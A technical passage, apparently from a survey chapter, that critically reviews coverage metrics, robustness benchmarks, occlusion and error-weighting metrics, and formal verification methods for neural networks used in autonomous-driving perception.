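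The first two terms push the chosen network's output away from the others' outputs, and the last raises coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. From 2,000 starting images, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks.

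Pei and colleagues measured the coverage term's contribution separately, by running the search on handwritten digits with and without it. In three runs, the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the search found fewer disagreements, for example 776 instead of 871. The term also made the generated images differ more from their originals, by 7% to 30% when measured in pixel values. The researchers count this as greater diversity, but an image that differs more from its original need not reveal a different kind of error.

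### The finer criteria of DeepGauge

A single threshold applies to every neuron, although one may normally output values around 0.1 and another around 5. DeepXplore also rescales each layer's outputs for every image, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An output of 2 becomes 0.2, below the threshold of 0.75, when the layer's outputs range from 0 to 10, but it becomes 0.8 and counts as activated when another image produces outputs from 0 to 2.5.

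Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, criticised both choices and proposed using each neuron's own range instead, from its lowest to its highest output on the training data. They defined five criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Share of sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Share of range ends that test images exceed, with two ends per neuron |
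| Strong neuron activation coverage | The same, for upper ends only |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one image |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Number of different combinations of most active neurons across all layers |

Suppose a neuron's training outputs range from 0 to 10 and *k* is 5. Test images that produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 reach two of the five sections, so multisection coverage is 40%. The output of 12 is above the training range and counts toward boundary coverage. If the neuron uses ReLU, its output cannot fall below 0, the lower end of the range, so its boundary coverage cannot exceed one half.

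Ma and colleagues tested the criteria with adversarial examples, which are images that an algorithm has altered so that the network misclassifies them, though a person would hardly notice the change. On a small network that classifies digits, adding 10,000 such images to the 10,000 ordinary test images raised multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. DeepXplore's neuron coverage barely changed at any of the four thresholds they tried. They concluded that higher coverage by their criteria could indicate a better chance of finding defects, but noted that more coverage does not necessarily reveal new ones.

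However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the enlarged sets had twice as many images and adding images can never lower any of the five measures. A fair control would have added 10,000 more ordinary images. The size of a test set can also determine the result by itself. On a large image classifier, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so the criterion measured little more than the number of images.

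The results also varied with the attack. On VGG-19, a classifier with about 16,000 neurons, images from a simple attack raised boundary coverage from 2.8% to 8.7%. Images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues describe as arguably the most effective, raised it only to 2.9%. This attack looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. Boundary coverage therefore seems to reflect how far an attack shifts neuron activations rather than whether the network is wrong.

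### Combinations of neurons

DeepXplore illustrates a hidden error with two neurons, one that responds to noses and one that responds to red. A network might misclassify a clown as a car because both neurons are active at once. But a test set containing only a red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons without activating them together.

The neuron k-activation metric, which Cheng and colleagues proposed for this kind of gap, applies the idea of k-projection to a layer of the network. Each neuron becomes a condition with the values 1 (on) and 0 (off), and the metric is the share of all on-off combinations of any *k* neurons that the data set produces. For a layer of *c* neurons it is

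M = (number of on-off combinations that occur) / ( C(c, k) · 2^k )

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* neurons from *c*. Take three neurons and three images with the activation patterns 110, 100 and 011. Every neuron is on for at least one image and off for at least one, so coverage is 100% for *k* = 1. For *k* = 2 there are three pairs of neurons with four combinations each. The images produce three, two and three of these, so coverage is 8 of 12, or 67%.

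A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, so the denominator for *k* = 2 is 32,640 × 4 = 130,560. A program can easily keep a table of that size. For *k* = 3, the table grows to about 22 million entries. The number of complete patterns is 2^256, about 1 followed by 77 zeros, so any data set can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

Keeping the table small limits what the score can measure. Twelve freely chosen patterns would be enough to produce every on/off combination for every pair among 256 neurons, so a test set can get a full score while covering very few complete patterns.

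The weights may make some neuron combinations impossible. For example, two neurons can never be on together if one's sum before ReLU is always the negative of the other's. An engineer can write a rule to exclude sunny nights from a list of driving conditions, but nobody knows in advance which neuron combinations to exclude. The formula counts the impossible combinations too, so a value of 80% could mean that a fifth of the behaviour is untested or that a fifth of the combinations cannot occur.

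The metric also relies on the working assumption that neurons in late layers detect features. Cheng and colleagues object to the plain percentage of activated neurons because a single neuron usually has little connection with the network's output. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to extract its own feature, but concede that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular object or property. Counting pairs captures more of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't establish what the neurons detect.

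### Comparing images of one scenario

Cheng and colleagues also use activations to check whether a scenario is as uniform inside the network as it appears on paper. They expect images of the same scenario, say a left bend on a wet road at night, to switch on similar numbers of neurons. The engineer picks a layer with *c* neurons and divides the possible counts, from 0 to *c*, into γ equal intervals. Each image goes into the group for its count. If group *j* is the largest, the metric is

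M = (images outside groups j − 1, j and j + 1) / (all images of the scenario)

With 256 neurons and eight groups, each group spans 32 possible counts of active neurons. Suppose 700 of 1,000 images have between 97 and 128 active neurons, 250 fall into the two neighbouring groups, and 50 lie further away. The metric is then 5%.

For this metric, a low value is reassuring. A high value can have several causes, such as wrong labels, a few strange images, or a scenario that is too broad, so Cheng and colleagues call for examining the reasons carefully. A low value is weaker evidence than it seems, because the metric ignores which neurons are on. Two images could each activate 100 of the 256 neurons and have none in common. The metric also depends on the number of groups. With only two groups, it is always zero, because every image is in the largest group or an adjacent one.

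### Whether more coverage finds more errors

Keeping the size of the test sets fixed avoids the flaw in the DeepGauge comparison. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did this in a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and different shares of adversarial examples. It measured each set's coverage of an image classifier with a metric modelled on MC/DC. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial examples was −0.54, so sets with more of them tended to have lower coverage. The paper's main study of five other structural metrics also found no substantial positive correlation.

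*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Fine-grained criteria create an enormous number of cells. In a preliminary exploration, adversarial examples appeared throughout these cells, while natural images were very sparse. Coverage-guided testing may therefore find errors because it searches for adversarial examples, with coverage adding little. The DeepXplore runs on digits fit this explanation, since the search found more disagreements when it ignored coverage.

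The most extensive test comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They used eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for small colour photographs and two that predict a steering angle. They took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that rewards an even spread of activations, which switches on more neurons. By varying its weight, they produced 2,095 test suites, which started from 100 images each. They then correlated neuron coverage at four thresholds with three properties of the suites:

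| Property | Strong positive correlations (above 0.7) | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last row covers bias towards certain answers. In one digit experiment, the researchers started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's answers were "8". Images of eights tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so a test generator can raise coverage by making images look more like eights.

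Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, another generator for driving scenes. Many were completely white but still had the original steering angle as their label. Nobody could steer by such an image, so we learn nothing about the network from a "wrong" answer to it. DeepXplore requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 255, but a white image meets that requirement.

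These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating images. They are less informative about measuring coverage on photographs from real roads. Average attack success fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight, but some loss was likely however useful coverage is, because the term and the attack both affect how the same pixels are changed. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective but do not call it useless.

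*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues generated images with a coverage-driven method and retrained networks on them. Coverage increased, but the quality of the networks did not improve accordingly.

Even if all the images were natural, high neuron coverage might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024), because the neurons learned their features from the training data. A network trained without snow may have no neuron that responds specifically to it, in which case neuron coverage would not reveal that the tests lack snow. K-projection coverage would reveal this gap if snow is on the list of conditions.

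### Measuring how neurons vary together

Defenders of coverage can reply that on-off counts are simply too crude. Yuan and colleagues presented a criterion without thresholds, called Neural Coverage (NLC), at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. For a layer of *m* neurons it is

NLC = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j | cov(i, j) |

The covariance cov(i, j) is positive if neurons *i* and *j* tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For *i* = *j*, it is the variance, which measures how widely one neuron's output spreads. NLC then adds up the results for all layers. Unlike a simple count, it reflects the distribution of the outputs and the relations between neurons.

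Yuan and colleagues found that NLC ranked test sets better than earlier criteria did. For example, they expected 10,000 real images to score higher than 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images. They also expected the full test set to score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers, and only NLC met this expectation.

In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute that NLC is a coverage criterion. Two images that give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10 produce a variance of 100. Adding images with the outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set has exercised everything that the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by updating the value only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the images. The final value is 62.5 if the images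 with +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a team cannot tell from its value when it has tested enough. Because it sums over all layers, one layer with large outputs can dominate the total. Neuron coverage and k-activation count discrete cells, so they have an upper limit and avoid NLC's dependence on order.

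Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash usually covers less code than a complete suite of passing tests. Coverage measures thoroughness, so there is no reason to expect a set full of adversarial examples to score higher than a varied set of normal images. This equally weakens the evidence from the negative correlations reported in 2020 and the favourable results from DeepGauge, because both rest on adversarial examples. It does not affect the findings on white images and biased answers. A better way to evaluate the metrics would be to plant different faults in copies of a network and check whether, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage expose more of the faults. Kim and colleagues use altered networks of this kind as stand-ins for real faults.

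### From a test-set measure to a score for one image

A car on the road has to judge one image at a time, and the share of neurons that a single image activates is not informative by itself. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu et al., 2024) instead scores each new image by how well the training data covered the neuron values that the image produces.

1. For each neuron, the method multiplies the output by a gradient, which expresses how strongly a small change in that output would alter the network's class probabilities. It then maps the product to a number between 0 and 1, the neuron's state. A large output that hardly affects the decision therefore counts for little.
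2. From the training images, the method records how often each neuron takes each range of states. This gives a density κ_i for neuron *i*, high for common states and near zero for rare ones.
3. A new image with the states s_1, …, s_N receives the score

score = (1/N) · Σ_i min( κ_i(s_i), r ) / r

The constant *r* is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. If *r* is 2, a state with density 5 contributes 1, a state with density 0.5 contributes 0.25, and a state that never occurred in training contributes 0. A low average suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, OOD inputs were images from a different data set. The car can compute the score without a label, but it must also compute the gradient for every image, which takes extra time.

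The score is meant to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, not to show that a test set was thorough. Researchers can measure that separation directly, so the dispute over test sets does not decide whether the score works. The score does share a weakness with single-neuron coverage. Because each neuron contributes separately, an unusual combination of individually common states can still be scored as familiar, although the gradient carries some information about the rest of the network. Comfort zones, which store whole on-off patterns from correctly classified training images, record the combination but not the size of each output.

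## Metrics from perturbed images, hidden image parts and the severity of errors

Coverage metrics describe what a data set contains or which neurons it activates. They do not measure how the network's answers change when snow covers the scene or a parked van hides half of a pedestrian, or which wrong answers do the most harm. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed further metrics for these questions and sorted the whole collection under four attributes. Robustness means distortions and adversarial changes do little damage. Interpretability means engineers can understand important aspects of what the network has learned. Completeness means the data cover the important scenarios, and correctness means the network does its task without errors.

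| Metric | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenario coverage (k-projection with *k* = 2) | completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-activation | completeness, correctness |
| Spread of activation counts within one scenario | robustness, interpretability, completeness |
| Performance for each scenario | completeness, correctness |
| Perturbation loss | robustness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | interpretability, correctness |
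| Occlusion sensitivity | robustness, interpretability |
| Weighted confusion | correctness |

The scheme contains no thresholds, so a team still has to decide which value of perturbation loss makes a network robust enough.

### Perturbation loss

Perturbation loss measures how much confidence a network loses when a program alters its input images. For a test set *D* and a list of image changes T_1, …, T_n it is

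M = (1/|D|) · Σ_x min_i [ NN(T_i(x, ε)) − NN(x) ]

Here NN(x) is the network's output for image *x*, such as the probability of the correct class, and ε limits the strength of each change. For each image, the minimum corresponds to the change that lowers the output most, and the formula averages these worst cases over the test set.

In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a network gives a photograph of a car a 0.91 probability of being a car. Of three changes to the photograph, the most damaging lowers that probability to 0.69, so the image contributes −0.22 to the metric. This change comes from FGSM, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The other classes share the remaining 0.31, so "car" is still the most probable class. The metric can therefore record a loss even when the network's answer stays correct.

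In the toolbox paper's traffic-sign example, Cheng and colleagues applied seven perturbations to a German sign that marks the end of a no-overtaking zone. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, cut the network's confidence in the right sign from 100% to 16.6%, and the network chose another sign. Over the complete data set, even the largest drop in confidence from haze or fog was close to zero. The researchers concluded that the network needed to handle snow and FGSM better.

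The toolbox reports the average and the largest drop for each perturbation. An engineer needs both, because an average loss of 0.04 can mean that every image loses 0.04, which is probably harmless, or that one image in twenty loses 0.8.

A good score applies only to the listed changes at the chosen strength. Adding a change to the list cannot improve the score, so two networks' scores are comparable only if they use the same list and the same ε. Testing also covers only particular versions of each listed change, whereas a formal proof can cover every change within a stated range.

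Training on perturbed images, which Cheng and colleagues recommend for improving the score, also makes the score less informative. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier evidence that networks trained on a variety of distortions still cope poorly with new ones. The benchmark therefore excludes its distortions from training. *RESBev* (2026) compromises by training on five corruptions, including fog, and testing on those and five others, including snow and darkness.

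### Corruption benchmarks for driving

A corruption benchmark standardises the changes made to images and their strengths so that researchers can compare networks. Michaelis and colleagues used 15 effects, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. They averaged a detector's score over all 75 combinations and divided the average by its score on clean images. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept 60% of its clean score on a set of fairly simple photographs but only 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

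Averaging over effects can hide a disastrous one. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tested 61 object detectors on general photographs, instead uses the score under the worst corruption. This is close to perturbation loss, but it averages over images before picking the worst effect, whereas perturbation loss picks the worst effect for each image and then averages. Suppose that snow lowers the score by 0.8 on one image and leaves another unharmed, while fog does the opposite. Each effect lowers the score by 0.4 on average, so the drop under the worst effect is 0.4, while perturbation loss is 0.8. The study also found that newer detectors had improved faster on ordinary images than on corrupted ones.

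For driving, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 networks that combine views from around the car into a map seen from above. They simulated eight camera problems at three severities. The table gives the clean detection score of three networks and the share of it that each kept:

| Network | Clean score | Fog | Darkness | Snow |
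|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 93% | 66% | 45% |
| BEVerse (smallest version) | 0.47 | 60% | 13% | 14% |
| SOLOFusion (full version) | 0.54 | 83% | 49% | 26% |

BEVerse scores higher than DETR3D on clean images but is nearly useless in simulated darkness, so a team that chose between them by their clean-image scores would pick the worse network for night driving.

A second sensor helps less if the network depends on it too heavily. Xie and colleagues blacked out the cameras of BEVFusion, which uses cameras and lidar. Its mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, fell by 9%. When they removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car, mAP fell by 89%. In their tests of corrupted cameras, they left the lidar data intact and excluded fog and snow because these can disturb both sensors.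 *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) includes disturbances that affect both sensors. Its simulated fog alters the images and removes lidar points depending on their distance, and its simulated snow adds false lidar points.

### Simulated and real weather

These results are useful only if simulated weather affects the network much as real weather does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each network's score on artificially corrupted images with its score on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across the networks, the average score over all artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score in real conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog.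 The artificial corruptions don't include darkness, so they compared altered brightness with real night and found a correlation of 0.27.

A high correlation means that the networks rank in much the same order on the artificial images as on the real ones, though the size of a drop may differ. For fog, even the ranking is unreliable, which weakens the evidence from the toolbox that its traffic-sign network resists fog.

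Real photographs avoid this problem, at the price of a less controlled comparison. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real images of bad weather and night. The table shows the range of losses in mAP over the five detectors:

| Objects | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
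| All classes | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |
| Cars | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| People | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Buses | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |
| Trucks | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |

The overall loss at night is large for all five detectors. The detailed results are less reliable, because the clear images came from one data set and the others from another, so part of each loss may come from different cameras or streets. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, which the study counts as a loss of zero. Fog is unlikely to make buses easier to find, so something else must differ between the two sets. There were also only 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images.

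Confidence values would not have revealed the losses. For the three YOLO detectors, Mahin and colleagues found that confidence matched the share of correct detections at least as well at night as in clear weather. This check covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so it leaves out missed pedestrians.

Pairing each degraded image with a clean image of the same scene separates the effect of weather from the effect of location. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated camera and lidar data for about 660 scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, applied 12 camera degradations at five severities to ten real driving clips of about four seconds each. The clips have no object labels, so a team can measure how a detector's output changes between the clean and degraded versions but needs its own labels to count missed pedestrians.

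Like lists of driving conditions, lists of corruptions have gaps. The 15 effects used by Michaelis and colleagues include neither sun glare nor dust, although Aher's list includes glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's camera-based driving system that involves both glare and dust. In nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, the system did not recognise in time that glare, fog or dust had impaired its view. The investigation had not led to a recall when the article was published, and the article does not trace the crashes to one network.

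### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation loss shows that a change hurts but not which part of the image the network depended on. Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity address this with a heatmap, which Cheng and colleagues compute as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and note the probability of the detected class, say "pedestrian".
2. Cover a small patch of the image, run the network again and record the new probability of that class. Repeat this for patches all over the image. In object detection, use the highest probability of the correct class among the boxes that still overlap the true box well.
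3. Choose a threshold ρ. A position is "hot" if covering it pushes the probability below ρ.
4. Use a hand-labelled outline of the pedestrian to find the positions at which the patch covers at least part of the person.

If *H* is the set of hot positions and *P* the set of positions on the person, then

interpretation precision = |H ∩ P| / |H|

occlusion sensitivity = |H ∩ P| / |P|

In the researchers' example, the heatmap has nine hot positions, and the person takes up 30 positions. Five of the hot positions are on the person, all around the head. Interpretation precision is therefore 5/9, or 56%, and occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, or 17%.

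The 56% would concern an engineer, because covering the background at four positions is enough to endanger the detection. Perhaps most pedestrians in the training data stood on pavements, and the network partly relies on the pavement. The engineer should test pedestrians in other surroundings and, if the network misses them, add such images to the training data. The 17% is more reassuring, since a small patch at most positions on the body leaves the detection intact. But the sensitive positions are all at the head, so the engineer should separately test pedestrians whose heads are behind a signpost or an umbrella.

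Occlusion sensitivity can be misleading by itself. If a network recognised pedestrians entirely by the pavement, no position on the body would be hot, and its occlusion sensitivity would be zero, the best possible score. Interpretation precision would reveal the problem because it would also be zero, which is the worst score on that metric.

Both values depend on a hand-chosen threshold, ρ. Raising ρ makes more positions hot, so occlusion sensitivity can only rise or stay the same, while interpretation precision can rise or fall. If no patch pushes the probability below ρ, interpretation precision is undefined because its denominator is zero. Both values also depend on patch size, because a large patch centred on the road beside a pedestrian may still overlap an arm and count as on the person.

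A heatmap shows where the output is sensitive, but not why the network decided as it did. If the network can recognise a pedestrian from the head alone or the legs alone, covering either one changes little, so neither appears hot even though the network uses both. A region can also appear hot when the network does not use it, because a plain square in the middle of a street is unusual and may itself lower the probability.

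### Which errors cost most

Accuracy counts all errors alike. Weighted confusion multiplies each kind of error by a penalty, and Cheng and colleagues give a rough order of severity for traffic, in which more plus signs mean a worse error:

| True object | Network says pedestrian | Network says vehicle | Network says background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
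| Background | + | + | correct |

If the network classifies a pedestrian as background, nothing prompts the car to brake, and it may hit an unprotected person. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is also risky, for instance because of the vehicle behind, but usually less so. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle, it has at least detected an obstacle.

The plus signs only rank the errors by severity, so the engineering team has to choose numerical weights. If each plus counts as one point, a detector that misses ten pedestrians gets 40 penalty points, and one that reports ten pedestrians who aren't there gets 10. But this would make one missed pedestrian as bad as four unnecessary brakings, which few people would accept. The table also ignores distance, and a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead is far more urgent than one a hundred metres away. The team can also use the weights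 in training, so that the optimisation prioritises avoiding the more severe errors.

The choice of weights has a direct effect on how a detector should behave. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, let the user set one number, λ, which is how many ghost objects are acceptable to avoid one missed object. Suppose that a box shows a real object with probability *p*. Discarding it costs λ · p on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the detector should keep the box if

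p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

It keeps every box that is at least 20% likely to be real when λ = 4, and every box that is at least 1% likely when λ = 99. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a single λ gives a missed pedestrian and a missed truck the same weight.

In bad conditions, limiting the number of missed objects leads to many more ghost objects. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Lower thresholds, set separately for the night conditions, brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 ghost objects per image.

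## Proving properties of a network for all inputs in a range

Perturbation loss covers only the altered images that someone has tested. In formal verification, an engineer specifies a whole range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program then tries to determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. For a network *f*, a set of allowed inputs *X* and a set of forbidden outputs *B*, the verification problem is

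Is there an x in X with f(x) in B?

If the program finds such an input, the engineer has a counterexample and can run the network on it to confirm the fault. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in *X*, tested or not. The program may also stop without an answer.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* uses the term "Boolean guarantee" for a definite yes-or-no answer. It distinguishes this from approximate guarantees, which only enclose the true result, and statistical guarantees, which have a stated error tolerance.

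### Interval analysis on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each lie between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. Interval analysis carries a lowest and a highest value for each number through the network:

1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and so does x2 − x1.
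2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5, but the property is true. At most one of the two neurons is on for any input, so y is the distance between x1 and x2 and never exceeds 1. The analysis got 2 by adding the highest value of h1, which occurs at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, to the highest value of h2, which occurs at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

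Interval analysis is sound: the computed range contains every output that can occur, though it may also contain outputs that cannot. The engineer can therefore rely on a proof that y is at most 2.5. If the proof fails, the property may still hold, because the analysis does not produce an input that violates it. In a deep network, the ranges tend to get looser from layer to layer because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

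### Keeping the relation between neurons

The toolbox by Cheng and colleagues can also use octagons, which store each neuron's range and limits on the sum and difference of any two neurons' values. On a plot of two neurons, the sum and difference limits cut the corners off a rectangle, leaving a shape with up to eight sides.

In the example, let u1 = x1 − x2 and u2 = x2 − x1 be the values before ReLU, so u1 + u2 = 0. If u1 is positive or zero, u2 cannot be positive, so h2 = 0 and h1 + h2 = u1, which is at most 1. If u1 is negative, h1 = 0 and h1 + h2 = u2, which is also at most 1. The octagon stores the limit h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which proves the property.

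Octagons take more computation than intervals. With four limits for each pair of neurons, a layer of 256 neurons needs 130,560 limits, while intervals need only 512. Octagons also lose relations among three or more neurons. Suppose the outputs of three neurons never add up to more than 1. The octagon only limits each pair's sum to 1, which allows 0.5 for every neuron and a total of 1.5.

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear formulas as bounds instead. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as a combination of such bounds with a search that splits hard problems into easier ones. For an input *u* between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(u) ≤ (u + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

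y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out again, and the property follows without an octagon.

Splitting the input range makes even plain intervals sufficient here. If x1 is between 0 and 0.5, then h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, then h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at most 0.5, so y is again at most 1.5. The property holds in both halves, so it holds over the whole range. Branch and bound keeps splitting wherever the bounds are still too loose.

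The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 4 pieces for two inputs, 32 for five, and about 2 × 10^25 for the 84 inputs of the highway network from 2017. For networks with many inputs, verifiers therefore often split the problem on a neuron instead, into one case where it is on and another where it is off.

### Exact methods and their cost

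An exact method replaces loose bounds with a full description of the network. In integer programming, each ReLU neuron gets a variable *d* that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with an input *u* between −1 and 1 and an output *h*, four inequalities are enough:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ u,  h ≤ d,  h ≤ u + 1 − d

If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = u. If d = 0, the first and third force h = 0. A solver that maximises y under these inequalities finds the true maximum of 1.

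A neuron needs the variable *d* only if its input can be both positive and negative. If interval analysis proves that the input always lies between 0.2 and 3, the neuron is always on and h = u. It therefore helps to run a fast analysis before the exact solver, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2017. Tighter bounds determine the state of more neurons in advance, but the remaining *n* neurons still allow up to 2^n combinations of on and off states.

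Constraint solvers search these combinations and use the conflicts they find to rule out others. NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, combines this kind of search with bounds on the neurons. In the small example, switching both neurons on would require x1 > x2 and x2 > x1 at once. The solver can record this conflict and skip every later combination that contains it. In a network of 40 neurons, one conflict between two of them eliminates a quarter of the trillion combinations.

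Verification is NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. One benchmark in the competition translates 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the hardness proof for coverage, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy all clauses, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at or below 0 solves the puzzle.

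A verifier is complete for a class of networks if it always reaches an answer given enough time. It can still end without a result if it has a deadline.

### The front-car property

The small network in the cruise-control example has ten slots and must not select slot 9 or 10 when the image shows only eight vehicles. To check this with the toolbox, the engineer calls a function named *verify* and supplies

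- the lowest and highest value of every input,
- the network,
- the constraint that slots 9 and 10 are empty,
- the forbidden result, which is that the network selects slot 9 or 10.

"The network selects slot 9" means that slot 9 scores at least as high as each of the nine other slots and "no target vehicle", which gives ten linear inequalities. All inequalities in a list must hold together, so a single list cannot express "slot 9 *or* slot 10", but the engineer can check the two slots separately.

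This problem is tractable because the network takes a few meaningful numbers as input instead of pixels. If each box takes four numbers, ten boxes need 40 inputs, and the lane adds a few more. The toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues shows the query but not its result, so it is not evidence that their network had the property.

Experience with aircraft suggests that such a check is feasible. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first verified ten properties of these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.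 They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

A proof of the front-car property would cover only images with exactly eight vehicles, so the engineer would need separate queries for images with zero to seven vehicles and with nine. The input ranges also include arrangements that never occur on a road, such as eight boxes in the same place. The engineer can exclude these with more constraints, but a constraint that also excludes a real arrangement, perhaps a car half hidden behind a truck, leaves that arrangement unchecked.

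The property is also easy to satisfy. A network that always selected slot 1 would never choose an empty slot when eight vehicles were present, but it would often choose the wrong vehicle. The car doesn't strictly need the proof either, since a line of ordinary code could reject any empty slot the network chose. The check is more useful for testing whether the network has learned to ignore empty slots, because a counterexample would show that it hasn't.

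### The size of image networks

A network that takes images has far more inputs and usually more neurons. One benchmark in the competition uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The benchmark's 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them.

Smaller classifiers can still exhaust a verifier. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used a method that trains networks to be easy to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each. The task was to prove that the classification stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to a fixed number of steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The images in CIFAR-10 measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and those in TinyImageNet 64 by 64. The table gives the figures that Ladner and colleagues report:

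| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Correct with proof | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
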